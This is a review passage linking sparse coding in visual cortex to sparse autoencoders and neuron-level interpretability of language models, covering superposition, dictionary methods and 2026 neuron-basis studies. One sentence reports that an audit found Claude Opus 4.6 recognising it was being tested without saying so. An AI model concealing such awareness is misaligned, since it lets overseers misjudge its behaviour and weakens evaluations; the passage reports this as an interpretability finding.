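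A code can also be too efficient to be useful. In *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, Stringer and colleagues (2019) recorded about 10,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex while showing the mice 2,800 natural images. They divided the population's activity into uncorrelated dimensions and ranked these by variance. A fully decorrelated code would give every dimension the same variance, but the variance of the nth dimension was roughly proportional to 1/n. They showed mathematically that if the variance fell off more slowly, the code could not be smooth, so tiny changes in an image could greatly change the response. The measured code seems to use as many dimensions as it can while still giving similar images similar responses.

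### How much redundancy do oriented filters remove?

Olshausen and Field also argued that a sparse code is more efficient because its outputs are closer to independent. *Natural Image Coding in V1* (Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge, 2009) measured how much oriented filters contribute to this independence by comparing ICA, which learns oriented filters, with a random decorrelating transform, whose filters have no regular shape.

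| Images | Redundancy removed by random decorrelation (bits per component) | Extra removed by ICA | ICA's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 4.07 | 0.13 | 3.2% |
| Grey | 3.13 | 0.08 | 2.4% |

Larger patches gave almost the same shares. When Eichhorn and colleagues fixed the reconstruction error, PCA needed up to 1 bit less per component than ICA. A two-parameter statistical model that ignored the shapes of the filters also described the images better than ICA did. Natural images therefore contain dependencies beyond pairwise correlations, but oriented linear filters remove few of them.

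These results make redundancy reduction a poor explanation for why simple cells have oriented receptive fields. They weaken the argument from energy less, because Eichhorn and colleagues measured bits and reconstruction error rather than the number of active units, and their codes had no more outputs than inputs.

### A deep network trained without labels

Simple cells belong to an early stage of vision, and later areas of the ventral stream, the pathway that supports object recognition, respond to complex shapes and whole objects. The leading models of these later areas are deep networks trained on tasks such as classifying photographs. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency* (Dittrich and Kinne, 2025) reviews evidence that such networks predict a substantial part of the responses in the macaque inferior temporal cortex, near the end of this pathway. Early layers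 best predict early visual areas, and later layers best predict later ones. This suggests an alternative to the efficient coding explanation, in which brains and networks develop similar features because they have to solve similar tasks.

In *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026) tested what a network could learn without a task. Each of its 11 layers first applies nine fixed filters, eight of which detect edges at different orientations. PCA then finds the combinations of filter outputs that vary most across natural images, and the layer passes only these on. Training proceeds one layer at a time, without labels or an error signal sent back through the network.

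PCA had failed to produce oriented patterns in Olshausen and Field's work, but this model doesn't need PCA to produce them because its edge detectors are built in. The model therefore can't explain where those detectors come from. Passi and colleagues chose PCA partly because of a theory that higher visual areas should devote most resources to the most variable features, which are easier to detect above noise. The scarce resource in this model is the number of channels each layer can pass on, and there is no limit on how many of them are active at once.

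Passi and colleagues tested whether people could recognise the features by showing participants 24 images that strongly activated one channel of the last layer, or 24 that activated it least. Participants then chose which of two other sets matched. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Network | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 68% |
| PCA in the last layer only | 60% |
| PCA in every layer, 10,000 images without labels | 87% |
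| Trained on a million labelled images | 96% |

The team then used each layer's activations to predict brain scans of eight people looking at natural scenes. A network trained with PCA alone predicted activity in the ventral stream much better than an untrained one. Adding training on labels improved the predictions further, but only from the sixth layer onwards. This hybrid network clearly outperformed one trained only on labels when each had 1,000 training images, but the two did about equally well with 10,000.

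The networks shared one architecture, so comparing them separates three influences that usually occur together. The untrained network shows what the architecture contributes, PCA adds the statistics of natural images, and labels add the task. All three contribute to the match with the brain. But the advantage of starting with PCA disappeared at 10,000 images, so the final match can't show how the brain arrived at its representations. The stronger argument for efficient coding is that it needs less data. The hybrid network also learned to classify objects from fewer images, even counting those used for PCA, and freezing its first five layers after the PCA stage hardly reduced its accuracy.

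### Similar features and shared causes

Oriented filters are even weaker evidence of a shared cause, because so many methods produce them. *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks* compares three networks trained with different objectives on a million patches of natural images. Only one used sparse coding with competition between units, but all three learned oriented filters. The blog post *What Sparseness Means for Brains, AI, and Learning* points out that the early layers of image classifiers trained on labels learn them too, and presents this as a sign that efficient learning leads to sparse codes. A simpler explanation is that natural images are full of edges, which many learning methods will pick up. Olshausen and Field considered their result unsurprising for this reason.

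Similar filters show that two systems have adapted to similar images, but not that the systems save the same resource, or any resource. A standard image classifier has no penalty for active units, so its oriented filters can't result from a need to save energy.

Properties that the theories predict differently are more informative. In the comparison of three networks, sparse coding produced the units most selective for orientation, and some V1 neurons are more selective than a simple filter could be. Experiments could also change one possible cause at a time. Passi and colleagues predict that people who look at images with unfamiliar statistics, without a task or feedback, will become more sensitive to the features that vary most, perhaps within minutes or hours.

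### What sparsity costs

A network that is deliberately made sparse may lose information about its input. Ramos, SaCouto and Wichert (2026), in *Binary Sparse Codes*, measured this loss with 1,000 images of handwritten digits. Every method they compared represented each image with 1,024 on/off units, exactly 16 of them on. Because the number of active units was fixed, "sparsity" in their results refers to how evenly a method used its units across all the images, on a scale from 0 to 1. They measured how much information a method preserved by whether similar images received similar codes.

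Methods that used their units more evenly generally preserved less of this similarity. An autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input, preserved the most, but mainly in versions that used some units far more than others. Only one method, in which small groups of units compete to represent part of the image, scored above 0.95 for evenness and still preserved a moderate amount of similarity.

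The trade-off did not hold on every measure. Codes that used units more evenly were usually better at placing images of the same digit next to one another. Dictionary learning, the method derived from Olshausen and Field's work, did worst at preserving similarity, probably because Ramos and colleagues had to convert its graded weights into on/off values. In Olshausen and Field's original code, the values of the few active units show how strongly each pattern is present, and the conversion discards that information.

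## Sparse autoencoders for interpreting language models

Researchers who want to understand a language model can accept a code that loses some information, as long as they can interpret what remains. They also have better access to their subject than neuroscientists do. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023) points out that researchers can record every neuron in a network at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test any input. But they often cannot make sense of individual neurons.

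### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Language models predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Most are transformers, which are built from two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process the information at each token separately. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream. The model's "neurons" are the units inside the MLP layers.

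*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things like this is called polysemantic. Biological neurons often mix concepts too, according to the Kempner Institute's *Mechanistic Interpretability*.

One proposed cause is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose two neurons have to represent three features. Each feature gets a direction in the plane of the two activations, with the directions 120° apart. To read a feature, the network projects the activations onto that feature's direction and sets negative values to zero.

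| Features present | Reading of A | Reading of B | Reading of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme works perfectly when only one feature is present and fails when two or more are, so superposition suits rare features. If each of three features is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together in only 0.03% of inputs. If each is present half the time, two or more occur together in half of all inputs.

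Superposition packs many features into few neurons because the number of neurons is the scarce resource. Energy-saving codes in the brain instead use many neurons and keep most of them silent. Superposition is closer to the tightly compressed code that Barlow came to reject, in which every neuron helps to represent many different events.

Polysemantic neurons can also have other causes. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* notes that a network could have no more features than neurons and still spread each feature over several neurons. Bricken and colleagues found another cause when they trained models to keep very few neurons active. Neurons responded to unrelated things even when only one neuron was active at a time.

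Training can favour polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated contexts, over neurons that respond to only one. For example, a model might have a single on/off neuron and see four equally common contexts, each followed by its own token. If the neuron is active in only one context, the model predicts that token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token) is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is active in two contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. A network with brain-like sparse activity therefore wouldn't necessarily be easier to interpret.

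### From pixels to activations

Bricken and colleagues instead left the model as it was and looked for features in its activations afterwards. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild another network's activations from a few active units of a large dictionary. Given a list of activations x, its encoder computes how active each feature is:

f = ReLU(W_e (x − b_d) + b_e)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, W_e is a matrix of learned weights, and b_d and b_e are learned constants. The decoder then rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of patterns, which are the columns of W_d:

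x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Training minimises the average over many tokens of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The training objective of a sparse autoencoder is the squared error plus a penalty on active features, as in Olshausen and Field's 1996 objective. Each pattern's length is fixed at 1, for the same reason the 1996 algorithm rescaled its patterns.

Sparse autoencoders take a language model's activations as input, whereas the 1996 sparse coding algorithm took image pixels. They also calculate how active each feature is in a different way. The 1996 algorithm searched for these values by letting units with similar patterns suppress one another until their activity settled. A sparse autoencoder's encoder calculates every feature's activity in one pass, and no feature's activity affects another's.

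The earlier two-pixel dictionary, with one pattern for each pixel and a third for both together, shows where this shortcut fails. The third unit should output 0 when only one pixel is lit. With a weight of 1.41 on each pixel and a constant of −1.41, an encoder unit correctly outputs 1.41 for the image (1, 1) and 0 for (1, 0). But it also outputs 1.41 for (2, 0), a single pixel that is twice as bright. No other weights would work at every brightness, because a positive weight on either pixel would make the unit respond to that pixel alone if it were bright enough, and without positive weights the unit can't respond when both are lit. A search handles all these images correctly, because when only the left pixel is lit, the left-pixel unit accounts for the light and suppresses the third unit.

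Training can reduce such errors. Bricken and colleagues found that when two features had similar patterns, their encoder weights pointed further apart than the patterns did, which made the features easier to distinguish. They preferred the encoder to a more powerful search partly because it was fast enough for billions of examples. They also reasoned that a more powerful search might find features that the language model couldn't use, since the model's own layers are about as simple as the encoder.

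The penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate every active feature. If a feature's true strength is a, minimising (a − f)² + λf gives f = a − λ/2. A later variant avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest activations. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) uses this variant on a transformer trained on brain recordings.

### The 2023 study

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic studied a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion sets of MLP activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and focused on the dictionary with 4,096. Of these features, 168 were never active in a sample of 100 million tokens and another 292 rarely were, so the team left them out of its analysis.

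One of the team scored features and neurons for interpretability without knowing which were which. The scale ran from 0 to 14, and each score covered a range of activation strengths, because a neuron can look consistent if one examines only its strongest responses. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the annotator couldn't even guess what it represented, while the median score for features was 12. Only one person scored the 412 ranges, which came from 162 features and neurons, but an automated test also favored features. Anthropic's model Claude read a description of each feature or neuron and predicted which tokens it made more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% expected by chance.

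One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. When the feature is strongly active, the share rises to 98%. Subtracting the feature from the activations made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No single neuron responds to Arabic script in the same way, and the neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The feature misses some Arabic tokens, such as the prefix "al-", which other features detect. A second model, trained from a different random start, had a feature whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the first feature.

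Replacing the neurons' activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction still lost 21% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions. A dictionary of 131,072 features cut the loss to 5.5%, but larger dictionaries also split features into finer ones. A dictionary of 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing data as text, while a dictionary of 4,096 had three, one of which responded mainly to digits. One large dictionary had over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts. The team concluded that there may be no correct number of features.

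They had also hoped to choose between dictionaries using a criterion from information theory, preferring the one that needed the least total information to describe the activations. This didn't work because dictionaries with hundreds of features active at once could have a lower total than sparser ones, and the total generally didn't correspond to how interpretable the features seemed.

### Why expect sparse features?

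A brain may use sparse codes because spikes take energy, but that reason doesn't apply to a standard language model. The model's training doesn't penalize active neurons, and its hardware usually does the same work whether or not an activation is zero. The analyst adds the sparsity penalty when training a sparse autoencoder, assuming that each concept is absent from most text and that only a few concepts matter at any one token.

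The sparsity assumption holds for Arabic script but would fail for a property that varies by degrees across nearly every token, such as formality. A sparse dictionary would have to break such a property into pieces or leave it in the reconstruction error. The assumption may also fail outside language. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) contrast a word like "serendipitous", which rarely appears in text, with a knight fork in chess, a useful concept that isn't necessarily rare.

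The method also assumes that each feature corresponds to a direction in the activations. Researchers writing in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread expect most methods to still work if some features need several dimensions, but they write that "it's back to the drawing board" if representations aren't linear at all.

Even when concepts are sparse, the penalty can lead the autoencoder to learn the wrong features. Suppose a model represents "the" and "physics" separately, in perpendicular directions. The penalty is 2λ for two features with strength 1, but only 1.41λ for a single feature representing "the in physics". A large enough dictionary will therefore tend to learn the combination, whether or not the model uses it. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged this possibility but thought many such combinations were real, because they would let the model make sharper predictions.

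### Random networks and repeated runs

Sparse features could also come from the text alone, even if the model has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues tested this by training autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model wrote a description of each feature, then judged whether the tokens marked in new text matched that description.

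The scores were often similar for trained and random models, especially the larger ones. They fell nearly to chance only in a control that gave each token a new random code every time it appeared. A random network evidently preserves enough of text's structure for an autoencoder to find features that people can describe. Similarly, many methods learn oriented filters from photographs.

Bricken and colleagues had run a similar check by shuffling their model's weights. They found many features for single tokens in the shuffled model, but could make little sense of the rest. The two results are compatible, because Heap and colleagues also saw a clearer gap between trained and random models when the models were smallest. In the larger models, they still found that features became more abstract with depth, depending less on any single token, only if the model was trained.

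Tests of how features affect a model's predictions are harder for a random network to pass. The autoencoder has no access to those predictions, so if removing the Arabic feature harms predictions of Arabic text, the model must have been using the information in that feature. Being able to describe accurately when a feature is active is weaker evidence, because the pattern may reflect only the text.

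The features an autoencoder learns also depend on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only these weights between runs on the Llama 3 8B language model. With about 131,000 features in each dictionary, only 30% were shared between runs. Bricken and colleagues had reported better agreement between their two small models, where a typical feature had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match, compared with 0.46 for neurons. If a dictionary can divide a cluster of related features in several equally good ways, some variation is to be expected, and no single run gives a definitive list of what a model represents.

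### Larger models and practical uses

After the 2023 study, Bricken and colleagues expected much of the remaining work to be engineering. An autoencoder for a layer of 10,000 neurons, with 100 features per neuron, would need about 20 billion parameters. In 2024, Anthropic applied the method to Claude Sonnet, then its mid-sized production model. *I am the Golden Gate Bridge*, an online discussion of the work, describes millions of concepts, with features that respond to the same idea in different languages and in both text and images.

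The method has been less successful on practical tasks. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results, including that simple classifiers trained directly on a model's activations detected harmful requests better than classifiers that used an autoencoder's features. By December 2025, the team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on more immediate problems, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, away from breaking models down completely and towards uses such as monitoring and investigating misbehaviour.

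Some newer tools don't need sparsity. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The information has to pass through ordinary text instead of a few active units. Anthropic used the tool when auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model had recognised that it was being tested but didn't say so.

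### The return to single neurons

In 2026, several groups questioned whether researchers needed to learn a dictionary of features. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with autoencoder features.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) revisits an early example of apparent superposition that its author, Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to find. In an image network, a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. The essay calls that reading a mistake, because no later neuron combines the pieces into a car feature again. Cammarata also trained an improved version of the network at sizes spanning a 300-fold range. The smaller networks had neurons for broader concepts, such as cars in general, rather than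 arbitrary mixtures. If that holds widely, a network that is short of neurons represents the world more coarsely instead of overlapping its features.

In current language models a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, so Cammarata counts the two signs, or "poles", separately. In preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how weak activations are treated and what counts as one job. Many poles that seemed to mix several jobs had developed from a single theme. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself".

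Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) tested a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, more systematically in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which saves computation by sending each token to a few groups of neurons ("experts"), so its design already limits how many neurons run. The 92.2% figure also leaves out one expert that is always on. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, calculated that with this expert included, the model needs 12% of its running neurons to keep the loss increase within 2.9%.

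inneratom-ai then applied that limit to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, which has no experts, the share of neurons needed at each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Larger models are sparser in relative terms, yet an analyst has about twenty times as many neurons to explain for each token.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output, as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel, so it looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs. But the tool is John the Ripper and the author is John the Evangelist, and in both cases the neuron adds the name John. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once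 in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Shone and Dunlap also found that facts usually depend on many neurons, but that most of those neurons represent related concepts.

| Study | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | Median neuron's score, out of 14 | 0 |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Neuron poles with one main job | about 90% |
| Shone and Dunlap, 2026 | Cases where a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once | about 1% or fewer |

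These results are not directly comparable. Bricken and colleagues scored a tiny model by hand, and the later studies used much larger models and better tools. Cammarata counts a neuron's functions across many texts, while Shone and Dunlap count what it adds on one occasion. A neuron that added different concepts in different contexts could score badly on Cammarata's measure and well on Shone and Dunlap's.

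In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons, without any extra training, detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using selected neurons to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods.

The findings on neurons leave open whether superposition occurs elsewhere in a model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that it probably occurs in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater. In the 2023 model, for example, the residual stream had 128 dimensions to carry the output of 512 neurons. Linsefors expects little superposition among the neurons, because overlapping features everywhere would create too much noise. On this view, a sparse dictionary may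 still be useful for the residual stream, even if researchers can read the neurons directly.
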